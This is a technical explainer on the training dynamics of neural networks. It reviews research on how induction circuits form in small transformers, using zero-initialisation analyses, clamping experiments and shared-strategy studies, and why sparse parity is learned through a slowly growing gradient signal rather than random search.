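An induction circuit can form without luck in the initial weights or in sampling. When every weight starts at zero, no part of the circuit is present, so there is no winning ticket to amplify. The population gradient has no sampling noise, so there is no random walk either. In the three-number version, even small samples would add no noise, because every sequence gives the same loss.

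This result depends partly on the simplified transformer. In an ordinary attention head, the query and key matrices multiply each other, and so do the value and output matrices. If all four are zero, their gradients are zero too, so training doesn't change them. Muşat and colleagues removed these saddle points by merging the matrices. An ordinary transformer needs some random starting weights to escape them, but as with two factors, almost any small random start is enough.

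Assuming that the query repeats the last item also makes the signal for β cleaner. If the query repeats the third of ten items, the averages at all later positions contain that item too. With no attention to self, the item's share is 1/5 at its own label and 1/6 at the next position, so the correct label leads only slightly. Muşat and colleagues needed the assumption to prove the order and the timing, but the circuit still formed in the experiment with all 19 numbers, where they chose the queried item at random.

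Symmetry also helps, because it leaves the first layer only one number to learn for the link between labels and items. An ordinary network has to learn that position 7 follows position 6, that 8 follows 7, and so on.

### Proofs that train one part at a time

Two earlier groups proved that gradient descent can build an induction circuit, but both decided in advance when each part would train.

Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, used sequences of characters with the pair statistics of Shakespeare's text. Within a sequence, each of a few trigger characters was always followed by the same character, but that character changed from sequence to sequence, so it could only be predicted from the context. From a trigger's second occurrence onward, a full two-layer transformer predicted the next character with at least 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about 55 per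 cent for a one-layer transformer.

Bietti and colleagues then froze most of a simplified transformer at random values and trained only three matrices, which correspond to α, β and γ. To find out how the three depended on each other, they held some of them fixed for the first 300 steps. The two attention matrices learned nothing until the output matrix had been trained, but the output matrix learned the right associations even while attention was still uniform. The matching matrix learned more easily with the previous-token matrix frozen than the previous-token matrix did with the matching matrix frozen, though training them together worked better still. The previous-token matrix also learned early positions much faster than late ones. Bietti and colleagues think this is because a trigger usually first occurs early in the sequence, so the previous-token head only needs to work there.

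Their theorem covers three gradient steps on the population loss, one for each matrix, in the order output, matching, previous token. The first step works because the correct answer is always in the context, while any other character is no more common than usual, so everything else cancels when averaged over all sequences with the same answer. The resulting predictions are still close to random, because a uniform average doesn't distinguish the answer from the other characters in the sequence. The output matrix can therefore learn the right associations well before the network becomes accurate.

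For the proof, Bietti and colleagues assume a single trigger, uniformly random characters, a vocabulary much larger than the context, and vectors with so many dimensions that random ones are almost at right angles. They also replace the second layer's softmax with a linear approximation when they train the first layer.

Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, proved that gradient descent can also learn the first layer before the second. In their task, each sequence has its own random table of probabilities that one token follows another, and the network has to estimate the table from the context. In a more general version, each token depends on some other earlier token instead of the previous one. The output part is fixed and already copies correctly. The first layer starts at zero, and the second layer starts at a small positive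 number β₀ times the identity matrix, so it already matches equal tokens slightly. Gradient descent on the population loss trains the first layer alone, and then the second layer alone.

The gradient on the first layer measures how much information two positions share. A token shares the most with the previous token, which it directly depends on, because information fades with every further link in the chain. Each position's attention score for the previous token therefore grows fastest, and by the end of this stage nearly all of its attention is on that token.

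The order is the reverse of the one Muşat and colleagues found, but the results agree. In the proof, the first-layer gradient is proportional to β₀, just as the gradient on α is proportional to β, so it would be zero if β₀ were zero. Nichani and colleagues give the network a correct copying part and a faint, perfectly aligned matching part, and show that these are enough to produce a previous-token head. Muşat and colleagues show where those two parts can come from. The two proofs also apply to different data, because Nichani and colleagues need a context much longer than the vocabulary and probabilities that are never too close to zero. Nichani and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer without fixing its weights in this form, and it learned the same structure.

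### Three numbers and a classifier

*The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024) described an induction circuit with three numbers before Muşat and colleagues derived theirs. Reddy's network also labels a query from item-label pairs, but it picks from a fixed list of labels and has a three-layer classifier on top of two attention layers. With 32 labels in the list and eight pairs in the context, accuracy rose slowly and then jumped. During the slow phase, attention in the first layer was still uniform, and the network learned to guess one of the labels in the context, which raises the chance of being right from 1 in 32 towards 1 in 8.

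Reddy then wrote down a loss with one number for each layer, representing previous-token attention, matching, and the classifier's response to the labels it reads. These play the same roles as α, β and γ. Starting from zero, gradient descent first raised the classifier's number slowly, then the other two quickly. Reddy constructed this loss by hand, leaving out sampling noise and the effects of short vectors, whereas Muşat and colleagues obtained their three numbers from a specific network, partly by proof and partly by observing which of the 19 grew.

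| Analysis | Starting point | Order of learning | Main simplifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muşat and colleagues | All weights zero | Copying, matching, previous token | Merged matrices; for the proof of the order, three numbers and a query that repeats the last item |
| Bietti and colleagues | Trained matrices zero, the rest random and frozen | The same, set in advance | One step per matrix; one trigger; very long vectors |
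| Nichani and colleagues | Copying in place, matching slightly positive, first layer zero | Previous token, then matching, set in advance | One layer trained at a time; very long context |
| Reddy | Three numbers at zero | Copying, then the other two | Loss written by hand; no noise |

### Partial signal or standalone benefit

The first step in the run of Muşat and colleagues, where γ grows and the loss falls to 0.95, can be read in two ways. One is that γ is useful on its own, because it lowers the loss while α and β are untrained. On this reading, not every part of the circuit is useless alone, and the run is a case of evolution. The network first learns to copy because copying gives a crude guess, and the attention layers later improve what it copies. The comparison with the eye fits quite well, since a light-detecting membrane also keeps doing the same job after a lens forms in front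 of it.

On the other reading, the first step uses a partial signal from the circuit itself. The number γ passes on whatever the second layer reads, and an untrained second layer happens to read a diluted version of the right answer. Without the attention layers, γ would have nothing to pass on and would bring no benefit, whereas a light-detecting membrane is useful without any lens.

Which reading is right depends on whether "without the other parts" means that they are untrained or that they are missing. In gradient descent the other parts are present but untrained, so the benefit is real for the purpose of explaining why training gets started. That doesn't imply that the network has learned a separate, simpler skill that could have been named in advance. The distinction doesn't matter for the previous-token part, because when β is zero, α drops out of the loss completely, and even a perfect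 previous-token head would bring no benefit. Nanda's argument about random tokens is therefore right about that head, but it doesn't rule out an evolutionary path that begins with copying.

The matching part depends less on the other parts than the textbook circuit would lead one to expect. In the three-number formula with ten pairs, a β of 100 would bring the loss below 0.001 even if α stayed at zero, provided γ adjusts. This is possible because the untrained first layer marks the correct label faintly, and a strong enough second layer can detect the mark. In the numerical solution, the loss falls to 0.25 with β only a little above 3, because α grows too. At least in this simplified setting, the previous-token head makes the circuit much easier to reach but isn't strictly necessary.

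Reddy tested what happens without the first step. If the list contains only as many labels as there are pairs, and each occurs once, every label is in the context of every sequence, so guessing a label from the context is no better than guessing from the list. In Reddy's formula, with *C* labels in the list and *N* pairs in the context, the initial slope for the classifier's number is (C − N)/(C(2N + 1)). With eight pairs, the slope is 0.044 for 32 labels, but for eight labels it is zero and the starting point becomes a saddle.

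With eight labels, only two of six runs learned to use the context properly. The other four moved slowly towards a worse solution. Reddy traced the split to the saddle, where small differences in the starting point lead in two directions. Near zero, the loss depends on the product of the matching number and the classifier's number, so it falls if both are positive or both are negative. The two outcomes are equally good in the plain product model, but not here. When both numbers are negative, the network attends to every label except the correct one and counts attention to a label as evidence against it. Attention weights cannot go below zero, so the network's attention soon has little left to improve, and progress is slow. When the list of labels is longer than the context, the first step raises the classifier's number, and the matching number then rises too.

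Whether luck matters therefore depends on the task. With 32 labels, the runs were very similar except in when the jump came. With eight, the initial draw determined whether a run succeeded, although the same circuit was still available to the network. The experiment fits the evolutionary row of the earlier table, since removing the reward for a simpler skill slowed the circuit's formation and often prevented it. But it cannot distinguish between the two readings, because the same change in the data removes both the benefit of guessing from the context and the partial signal for the classifier.

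Some networks may not have to learn the copying step. Many language models use the same matrix to represent input tokens and to score possible next tokens, which is called weight tying. Reddy points out that this could make the slow phase unnecessary, because the output side would match the input tokens from the start. Copying would then be partly in place at initialisation by design, without a lucky draw.

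## Few-shot image labelling with parts of the circuit held fixed

In the analysis of zero starting weights, three parts strengthened each other, but the transformer was much simplified. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (*What needs to go right for an induction head?*, 2024) looked for such parts in an ordinary two-layer transformer with random starting weights. They made some of the circuit's computations behave as they would in the finished circuit from the first training step, and watched how the rest developed.

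### The task and its plateau

Each training sequence contains two images of different handwritten characters, with a label after each, and then a query image that repeats one of the two. For example, if the sequence is A 0 B 1 A, where A and B are images, the correct output is 0. The pairing of characters with labels changes at random from sequence to sequence, so the network has to find the answer in the context. Researchers call this few-shot learning because the network gets only a few labelled examples.

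Singh and colleagues used 50 characters as classes, with one image of each, and five labels. The characters form 1,225 pairs and the labels form ten. They kept two of the label pairs for testing and trained on the other eight. Each combination of a character pair and a label pair gives eight sequences, because the images can come in either order, the labels can too, and the query can repeat either image. That makes 78,400 training sequences. The transformer consisted only of two attention layers with eight heads each. A run of a million sequences took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop.

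A network that gives all five labels equal probability has a loss of log 5, or about 1.61. In training, the loss first fell to log 2, about 0.69, and stayed there while the network split its probability about evenly between the two labels in the context and was right half the time. Then the loss dropped suddenly to almost zero, and accuracy reached 99.99 per cent. The network also did well on 100 characters it had never seen and on the two label pairs kept for testing, so it had not simply memorised the sequences.

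The height of the plateau shows that some copying comes first here too. To rule out three of the five labels, the network must already carry labels from the context to the output, though it can't tell which one is right. Singh and colleagues found that first-layer heads supplied part of this early output directly. At the end of training, cutting the direct connection from the first layer to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, so some of the early guessing may have relied on parts that the finished circuit doesn't use.

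### How clamping works

Removing a part from a finished network shows whether the network needs that part now but, as Barez and colleagues point out, not what caused an ability to develop. Another method tracks quantities through an ordinary training run, as Reddy did with attention patterns. But if all the parts of a circuit grow together, the quantities tracked for each part may all jump at once, whichever part was delaying the others.

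In clamping, the training program replaces the output of a chosen part with what a perfect version of that part would produce on every input, while gradient descent trains everything else. Barez and colleagues describe a forerunner in which Olsson and others built the previous-token head's contribution into the attention computation, which allowed an induction circuit to form within a single layer.

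Singh and colleagues motivate the method by extending Jermyn and Shlegeris's two-vector model to three. The network learns vectors **a**, **b** and **c**, whose targets are **a**\*, **b**\* and **c**\*, with the loss

L = ½ Σ (a\*_i b\*_j c\*_k − a_i b_j c_k)²

If **b** and **c** are already at their targets, gradient flow gives

d**a**/dt = |**b**\*|² |**c**\*|² (**a**\* − **a**)

The error in **a** then shrinks exponentially, with no plateau. As in the product model, a plateau appears when only **c** is at its target, and it is longer when nothing is clamped. We can therefore use clamping to find out how many interdependent parts remain. If the loss curve still has a plateau, there are probably at least two.

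During ordinary training, Singh and colleagues measured how closely **a** pointed towards its target, and what the loss would have been at each moment with **b** and **c** corrected. Both measures jumped suddenly, although **a** learns smoothly when the other two vectors are already correct.

### Five steps and three subcircuits

Singh and colleagues divide the work of an induction circuit into five steps:

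1. A first-layer head attends to the previous token.
2. It copies what it finds there into the current position's residual stream.
3. A second-layer head reads its queries, keys and values from the right parts of the stream.
4. It matches the query against the keys.
5. It copies the value it has attended to into the output.

The clamping runs used a single second-layer head because one was enough to produce the phase change. Singh and colleagues first gave one first-layer head a perfect previous-token attention pattern, which covers step 1. The phase change still occurred, with a similar shape and only a slight shift in timing, as one would expect if the pattern has no benefit until the second layer uses it.

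Making all eight first-layer heads attend to the previous token slowed learning severely. Singh and colleagues suspect that some first-layer heads help the second layer copy, and a test on the trained network supports this. Three of its eight first-layer heads attended to the previous token. Removing the other five cut accuracy to 34 per cent, even with the second layer's attention patterns kept intact. The textbook account describes the first layer as a source of previous-token information and omits this second function.

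Next, they clamped the whole first layer, steps 1 and 2, by giving the second layer the information that perfect previous-token heads would supply. The plateau remained, but the phase change lasted about 75,000 iterations instead of 200,000. (An iteration appears to mean one training sequence, since a whole run has about a million sequences in batches of 32.) The clamp also made the task somewhat easier by keeping the previous token's information separate from the current token's, whereas an ordinary network adds them together in the stream.

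They then clamped the whole match operation by making the second-layer head put all its attention on the correct label. This left only copying to be learned, and the loss fell along a smooth exponential curve. When they instead clamped copying, the loss plateaued briefly and then went through a phase change that lasted about 50,000 iterations. When they also clamped the first layer, only the second layer's matching was left to learn, and the curve became nearly exponential.

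Singh and colleagues infer three interacting subcircuits from these runs. The first layer attends to the previous token and copies it forward, the second layer matches queries to keys, and a copying subcircuit carries the chosen label to the output. Earlier work had mostly treated copying as the easy part. The three subcircuits correspond in function to α, β and γ, the numbers Muşat and colleagues later derived for their simplified transformer. The main clamping results held for all five sets of initial weights Singh and colleagues tried.

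The evidence is weaker for the first layer than for the other two subcircuits. Singh and colleagues describe no run in which matching and copying were both clamped and only the first layer had to learn, so its smooth growth is an inference. A subcircuit can also learn smoothly even if it contains more than one matrix. Copying multiplies several matrices together, yet its curve had no plateau, presumably because the matrices did not start close enough to zero to slow each other's learning.

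An imperfect match operation can also get copying started. Singh and colleagues clamped one second-layer head to split its attention between the two labels in various proportions. As they moved from full attention on the correct label towards an even split, the loss curve changed from a fast exponential to a slower one, and at an even split the usual plateau returned. Copying can therefore grow steadily even when the head attends only slightly more to the correct label. If so, a random walk would only have to produce that small difference in attention.

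The network also learned the task when all its attention was fixed on the wrong label. It did so by copying both labels from the context and subtracting the wrong one. Ordinary training sometimes produced this "anti-induction" solution too when the task had only two labels in total. In that case both labels are always in the context, and most of Reddy's networks moved toward a similar solution under the same condition.

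### Starting a language model with finished parts

In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) tried something similar in a 127-million-parameter language model. They copied attention heads from a model trained on English into a model whose other weights were random, and let training change the copied heads. After training on 30 million words, they compared the benefit of copying only the heads with the benefit of copying all the trained weights except those specific to the vocabulary.

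The trained model's first layer alone gave 14 per cent of the full benefit. Adding two previous-token heads from the next layer raised this to 64 per cent, while adding four induction heads instead raised it to 39 per cent. The first layer with all six heads gave 79 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for the first layer with six random heads. The previous-token heads therefore helped much more than the induction heads. Bietti and colleagues had found a similar asymmetry in their small transformer.

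In the image task, one perfect attention pattern made almost no difference. Copying heads had a larger effect, probably because it supplied more of the circuit. The copied heads included the weights that write information into the stream, as well as the attention pattern. The copied first layer also supplied a constant signal that the previous-token heads needed to work.

### More classes or more labels

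If three subcircuits have to grow together, anything that slows one of them should delay the whole circuit. Singh and colleagues increased the number of characters and then the number of labels, and both increases delayed the phase change. They then repeated the runs with two subcircuits clamped to see which of the three had slowed down.

With more characters, matching took longer to learn but copying did not. With more labels, copying became much harder and matching was unaffected. Both results make sense, since more characters require finer distinctions between images, and more labels require the network to reproduce more outputs. With only the first layer clamped, both changes delayed learning, so that run alone could not have shown which part each change affected. The pattern mostly held with other initial weights, although networks sometimes learned 15 labels as quickly as ten.

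*The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) reports that on a similar recall task, the plateau's length was proportional to V^0.79 · N^2.25, where *V* is the vocabulary size and *N* is the number of pairs in the context. Doubling the vocabulary therefore makes the plateau about 1.7 times as long. Doubling the number of pairs makes it almost five times as long, compared with the four times that Muşat and colleagues' theory predicts. Slow growth explains such a regular dependence on the data more easily than a search for a rare lucky configuration does.

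### One second-layer head at a time

In the full network, all eight second-layer heads developed some induction behaviour. Head 3 formed first and was the strongest. It solved 98 per cent of the sequences by itself, but the network also solved about 98 per cent without it because the weaker heads could together replace it.

Singh and colleagues tested whether the network needed that particular head to learn the task. They retrained it eight times from the same initial weights, each time switching off all but one of the second-layer heads from the start. All eight networks learned the task almost perfectly, but more slowly than the full network, and their phase changes came at different times.

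Head 3 learned fastest alone and was also the first to form in the full network. This fits the idea that the heads' different starting weights give some of them an advantage. The other heads did not keep the same order. Head 1 was the second to form in the full network and the second strongest, but the third slowest to learn alone. Across five sets of initial weights, heads that learned quickly alone tended to be stronger in the full network, but the relationship was fairly loose.

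One reason may be that the second-layer heads share a first layer. Once head 3 starts to use previous-token information, training strengthens the first-layer heads that supply it, and every other second-layer head can then use the same information. Head 1 might have benefited from head 3's early progress in this way. When Singh and colleagues trained head 3 with just one other head, the loss curve came close to the full network's, but the order of the phase changes still did not match.

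This sharing may also explain why head 3 did not take over completely. In the earlier model of two separate three-factor circuits, the circuit that started with a 10 per cent advantage came to supply nearly all the output. Those circuits had no parts in common, whereas the attention heads here could help each other.

### Luck in which head forms, when, and whether

In this task, the initial weights influence which head becomes strongest and when the circuit forms. This supports only a weak version of the lottery-ticket account, because all eight heads started with usable weights and the network would have learned the task whichever one had the best start.

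Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test on a related task in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. They identified the three first-layer heads that acted as previous-token heads in a trained network, then retrained it from the same initial weights with those heads switched off throughout. The induction circuit still formed, slightly later and using other heads, so it can't have needed a rare fragment present only in those three heads.

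Noise during training mattered even less. In both studies, changing the order of the training data made little or no difference, whereas we would expect more variation under the random-walk account. These runs changed the noise without removing it, so some noise may still be useful, but the results suggest that no particular sequence of noise was needed.

The initial weights also affect how the first layer passes information to the second. Singh and colleagues (2024) took trained first layers from three runs with different initial weights and froze each beneath an untrained second layer. The second layer had the starting weights from one of these runs, and it learned much faster above that run's first layer than above the other two, although all three did the same job. A first layer can write the same information into many different directions of the residual stream, and this one had apparently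 learned to use directions that suited the second layer's starting weights. This is why the researchers usually clamped a part's output rather than its weights.

Even when the initial weights decide which circuit wins, they can do so indirectly. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, studied a transformer with three layers and one head per layer, where an induction circuit can use any two of the layers. Varying just two starting values changed which circuit won, often with a sharp boundary between outcomes.

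The circuit in layers 2 and 3 tended to win when its own matching part started large. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 needed both its own matching part and that of the circuit in layers 2 and 3 to start large. Musat and colleagues suggest that the large matching part in layers 2 and 3 held back the remaining circuit, in layers 1 and 3. If so, picking the circuit whose matching part starts largest would not reliably identify the winning ticket.

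In language models, the initial weights of the transformer layers may not determine where induction heads form. Fittschen and colleagues trained one randomly initialised set of layers three times, each time with different token vectors, tokenisers (the programs that split text into tokens) and data orders. None of the 144 heads became an induction head in more than one run. The experiment doesn't show which of the three changes was responsible, and the new token vectors are part of a new initialisation. But the result makes it unlikely that ready-made fragments in particular heads determine where the circuit forms.

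The heads that form first may not last either. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed three language models with roughly a billion parameters each. The induction heads present when the circuit first formed had only about a one-third overlap with those in the finished model. A search for winning tickets that starts from the finished circuit could therefore miss the heads that first formed it.

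Whether a circuit formed depended more on the task and the network's design than on the initial weights. In the 2025 experiments, the induction circuit did not form when the data had too few classes and too few images of each. In the two-layer network, it did not form with either of two common ways of encoding position, only when the network could learn its own position vectors.

### Parts shared by two strategies

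The 2025 paper by Singh and colleagues also offers evidence on the evolutionary account. Its task has 12,800 classes of characters with 20 images each, and each class keeps the same label throughout training. The context always includes an image from the query's class with its correct label. The network can therefore use an induction circuit to find the matching image and copy its label. It can also memorise each class's label, then find the query's label in the context and copy it. Singh and colleagues call this second strategy context-constrained in-weights learning, and it needs only one attention layer.

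The network was tested on contexts with the two labels swapped, because the strategies then give different answers. An induction circuit gives the label shown beside the matching image, while the memorised strategy gives the label from training. The induction strategy appeared first and dominated for a while, but it faded with further training and the memorised strategy replaced it.

The two strategies used almost the same second layer. Singh and colleagues took the second-layer weights from the end of training and put them into the network at earlier stages. After the initial plateau, this made little difference to the network's behaviour, even when the induction strategy was dominant. The first layer did change, as its heads shifted from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one.

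This reuse is possible because the second layer compares the query with whatever the first layer has written at each label. In the induction strategy, the first layer writes the image that precedes the label. In the memorised strategy, Singh and colleagues believe it writes a typical image vector for the label's class, though they could not confirm this directly. In both cases the second layer copies the label with the closest match.

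They then tested whether the sharing helps the induction circuit form. When they shuffled the pairing of classes and labels in every sequence, memorisation became useless, and the network got stuck on a plateau. The induction circuit thus formed more easily when memorisation was also possible. On the same shuffled data, a network learned quickly if its second layer and output weights were clamped at their final values from the standard run.

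Those final weights came from a network that had used an induction circuit earlier, so they might have kept traces of it. Singh and colleagues therefore trained another network on data that only the memorised strategy could solve. Second layers from this run also allowed the induction circuit to form, but only if they were taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training. Earlier layers had presumably not learned enough, and later ones had probably become too specialised.

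This is good evidence that a part built for one purpose can help a network build an induction circuit, as in the evolutionary account. The second layer in the stricter test had never received any reward for induction. Taking away the memorised strategy also greatly slowed the circuit's formation, which fits the account's prediction about removing such rewards.

In the version that Nanda and colleagues described, a network first learns a previous-token head because it is useful alone. Here the reused part was the second layer, which matches and copies. The memorised strategy was also the slower of the two in ordinary training, so the induction circuit did not depend on a simpler skill being finished first. Both strategies reinforced the same second layer while it was still developing. The memorised strategy helped the induction circuit form, but not the other way round. When Singh and colleagues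 stopped first-layer heads from attending to the previous token, the induction circuit could not form, but the memorised strategy developed at about the usual pace.

Copying may account for much of the benefit. In the 2024 experiments, copying got harder as the number of labels grew, and this task has 12,800 of them. The clamped second layer supplied both matching and copying, so we can't tell from this experiment how much each contributed.

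The strategies also compete, because the first layer can't fully serve both at once. This is why Singh and colleagues use the word "coopetition". Once the memorised strategy had fully formed, the induction circuit no longer appeared, even on data where it would have worked.

An extension of the three-vector model reproduced this history. One strategy is a product of **a**, **b** and **c**, and the other is a product of **d**, **b** and **c**. The shared vectors **b** and **c** represent the second layer, and a penalty discourages the network from having both **a** and **d**. The vector **d** takes longer to learn because it has 160 dimensions and the others have 20, but the loss slightly favours the strategy that uses it. In simulations, the strategy with **a** usually formed first and later disappeared. When the loss didn't favour its rival, the strategy with **a** stayed. This suggested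 making the induction strategy as good as its rival in the real task. To do this, the query was changed to repeat the exact image in the context instead of showing another image of the same class, and the induction circuit persisted.

Learning a simpler skill can also delay a harder one. Musat and colleagues studied a two-layer transformer that could memorise common pairs of tokens through a direct route from input to output, which shared no attention head with the induction circuit. They proved that once the network has learned this route, the gradient on the induction circuit shrinks to roughly the fraction of the data that the network can't predict from memorised pairs. If 10 per cent of the tokens are too rare to memorise, and the other 90 per cent have an unusual partner one time in ten, that fraction is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19 per cent. In that case the induction circuit receives less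 than a fifth of the gradient it would otherwise get, and forms later.

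## Sparse parity, where no smaller part of the answer carries information

In the item-label and image tasks, networks made an early gain by copying labels from the context before they could tell which label was right. Sparse parity offers no such first step. The input is a row of *n* bits, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The experimenter secretly picks *k* positions and keeps them fixed, and the label is the product of the bits at those positions. It is +1 when an even number of those bits are −1, and −1 otherwise. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) compares the task to a light bulb wired to *k* of *n* switches, where flipping any one of the *k* always toggles the light. The network sees random settings of all the switches and must work out which ones matter.

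### Why no smaller part helps

Suppose there are three hidden bits. Their eight combinations are equally likely.

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | + |
| + | + | − | − |
| + | − | + | − |
| + | − | − | + |
| − | + | + | − |
| − | + | − | + |
| − | − | + | + |
| − | − | − | − |

Each bit equals the label in four of the eight rows, and so does the product of the first two bits. Someone who knows both x₁ and x₂ still can't do better than guess, because the label also depends on x₃.

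The same holds for any *k*. Any function that ignores at least one hidden bit has exactly zero correlation with the label, because flipping that bit reverses the label but leaves the function's value unchanged. With ten hidden bits, a network that computed the exact product of nine of them would predict the label no better than chance.

Parity is therefore the strictest test of the claim that a circuit's parts have no benefit alone. The claim was exactly true of only the previous-token part in the induction circuit, but in parity it is true of every smaller set of hidden bits. The evolutionary account doesn't apply here, because there is no simpler skill the network could learn first that would reduce its loss.

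However, the proof covers only functions that ignore at least one hidden bit. A majority vote of x₁, x₂ and x₃ depends on all three, and it differs from the label in six of the eight rows, so the reverse of the vote is right 75 per cent of the time. An untrained neuron computes a similar vote over all its inputs, with random weights. Parity can therefore still provide a partial signal, even though no smaller part of the answer is useful alone.

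### Many networks learn it anyway

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained a wide range of networks on the task: two-layer networks with two kinds of activation function, single neurons with specially shaped activations, transformers, and networks that multiply several weighted sums together. Every training step used fresh random examples. The instances were small, such as three hidden bits out of 50, though some timing experiments used up to eight hidden bits.

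All these kinds of network could learn parities. Accuracy stayed near 50 per cent for a long time and then jumped. The number of steps before the jump grew roughly as a power of *n*, with an exponent proportional to *k*.

Barak and colleagues found that SGD does not solve parity by random search, even though parity looks like the ideal case for the random-walk account. A blind search would take just as long, since there are 19,600 ways to choose three positions out of 50, and in general the number of possible sets grows as n^k. A network whose weights wandered at random until they hit the right set would also show the same flat loss and sudden jump, with similar scaling.

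### A small difference between gradients

Consider one neuron that adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight w_i. It outputs the sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. The rest of the network multiplies this output by a further weight *u*. At the start of training, the network's total output is close to zero, so gradient descent on the squared error pushes w_i by an amount proportional to

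u · E[active · x_i · y]

Here *y* is the label, "active" is 1 when the neuron's sum is positive and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over all inputs.

If *i* is one of the hidden positions, x_i appears twice in the product x_i · y and cancels out because x_i² = 1, leaving the product of the other k − 1 hidden bits. If *i* is not a hidden position, nothing cancels and x_i · y is a product of k + 1 bits. The push on a weight depends on how closely the neuron's activity correlates with the corresponding product. Activity is a vote over all the inputs, and a vote correlates more weakly with larger products.

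A case with three inputs is small enough to check by hand. Let the label be x₁x₂, so x₃ is irrelevant, and let all the neuron's weights be 1. The neuron is active on the four of the eight input combinations that have at least two plus signs. Averaging over all eight combinations gives a push of +¼ on both w₁ and w₂, and −¼ on w₃. If *u* is positive, the two relevant weights grow and the irrelevant one shrinks. If *u* is negative, the opposite happens, but a network with many neurons will have both kinds.

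With more inputs, the pushes become smaller and more unequal. For an odd number of inputs *n*, an even *k* and weights that all equal 1 or −1, the relevant push is (n − k)/(k − 1) times as large as the irrelevant one. The table gives the sizes for 51 inputs, ignoring signs and setting *u* to 1. It also shows how many examples the network must average over before the relevant push is as large as the sampling noise.

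| Hidden bits | Push on a relevant weight | Push on an irrelevant weight | Examples needed to match the noise | Possible sets of hidden bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.0011 | 160 | 1,275 |
| 4 | 0.0011 | 0.000073 | 380,000 | 249,900 |
| 6 | 0.000073 | 0.0000081 | 94 million | 18 million |
| 8 | 0.0000081 | 0.0000013 | 7.6 billion | 637 million |

Barak and colleagues call the difference between the two pushes a Fourier gap, because a function's correlations with products of its input bits are called its Fourier coefficients. The gap shrinks in proportion to n^(−(k−1)/2). The number of examples needed to detect an average grows with the inverse square of its size, so detecting the gap should take about n^(k−1) examples.

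The exponent comes from multiplying the small influences of the relevant bits. In a neuron with *n* weights of similar size, each input has an influence of about 1/√n on the output. The gradient on one relevant weight is roughly proportional to the product of the influences of the other k − 1 relevant bits. This is again the derivative of a product of *k* factors, each starting at 1/√n. With 100 inputs, the relevant weights behave much like factors that start at 0.1, and as they grow, they strengthen each other's gradients.

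The early growth barely shows in the loss, for the same reason as in the product model. With 51 inputs and four hidden bits, the product of the four shares starts at about 0.0004 and is still only about 0.006 after all four have doubled. Barak and colleagues plotted the largest distance any weight had moved from its starting value and found that it rose gradually while the loss and accuracy were flat. Nanda and colleagues later looked for similar measures of hidden progress in modular addition.

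Barak and colleagues proved that the gap is enough for learning when *k* is even, the starting weights are all 1 or −1, and each batch has about *n^k* examples. The network's width can depend on *k* alone. Batches this large remove nearly all the sampling noise, so noise can't explain why the network learns here.

The restriction to even *k* comes from a symmetry. Flipping every input bit flips a majority vote but leaves a product of an even number of bits unchanged, so their correlation is zero. When *k* is odd, *k* − 1 is even, and the gradient on the relevant weights is zero. A bias, a constant added to the neuron's sum, breaks the symmetry, and networks in the experiments also learned three-bit parities.

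Ordinary training uses much smaller batches than those in the theorem. With 32 examples per step and four hidden bits out of 51, the noise in one step's gradient is about a hundred times as large as the useful signal. But the signal has the same sign at every step, so its total grows linearly with the number of steps, while the total noise grows only with the square root. The two totals are equal after about 12,000 steps, assuming the weights have stayed close to their initial values.

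The general theory for small batches is less complete. According to *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), researchers conjecture that fully connected networks of limited size need at least on the order of n^(k−1) steps on fresh data if their initial weights favour no particular direction. Proofs exist only under specific assumptions, such as training on the population gradient with added noise. The same paper notes that revealing one of three hidden bits as a hint leaves a two-bit parity, which a network can learn from a number of examples roughly proportional to the input length. Clamping parts of the induction circuit worked in a similar way, since it left fewer parts to grow together.

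### Evidence against random search

The distribution of training times gives a direct test of whether training is a random search. If each step had the same small chance of finding the answer, a run would be most likely to succeed on its first step, and about 7 per cent of runs would finish within a tenth of the median time. Barak and colleagues repeated the training many times and found no such early finishes.

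In another experiment, the runs in each group shared initial weights but trained on different random examples. Loss curves and finishing times were similar within each group and differed more between groups. If training were a random search driven by noise, the choice of examples should have mattered most. The effect of the initial weights on training time fits a mild form of the lottery-ticket account.

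A random walk through weight space would also have far more to search than the n^k possible sets. The starting weights are spread over all *n* inputs, and nothing in the network favours solutions that use only a few of them. The chance that such weights start close to a correct solution shrinks exponentially with *n*. Training time grew only as a power of *n*, so a random walk would be far too slow to explain it.

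If every neuron searched independently, a network with a thousand times as many neurons should finish about a thousand times sooner. Barak and colleagues found no such speed-up, even at widths of up to 3 million. A gradually accumulating gradient explains this better, because each neuron's weighted sum of the inputs already includes the hidden bits, and each neuron needs time to increase their weights.

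Networks learned even when 49 per cent of the training labels were wrong. Flipping labels at that rate shrinks the average gradient to 2 per cent of its usual size but doesn't change its direction, so averaging over enough examples can recover that direction.

Sampling noise still affects how long training takes, because it determines how many examples a network needs before the small difference becomes detectable. In these experiments noise made the circuit harder to find, whereas in the random-walk account noise is how the network finds it.

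### A limit on every gradient method

SGD takes almost as long to learn a sparse parity as a random search would, even though it doesn't search at random. This is because gradients carry very little information about parities, whatever the network.

The proof uses the statistical query model of learning, in which the algorithm can query averages over the data but not individual examples. Each answer may be wrong by up to some tolerance τ. Gradient training fits this model because each entry of the gradient is an average. With *m* examples, the typical error in that average is about 1/√m.

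Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. If a function's values lie between −1 and 1, the squares of its correlations with all the parities therefore add up to at most 1, and at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation with it larger than τ. For the other parities, an answer of "about zero" is within the permitted error τ. One gradient entry can thus test at most 1/τ² possible sets at a time.

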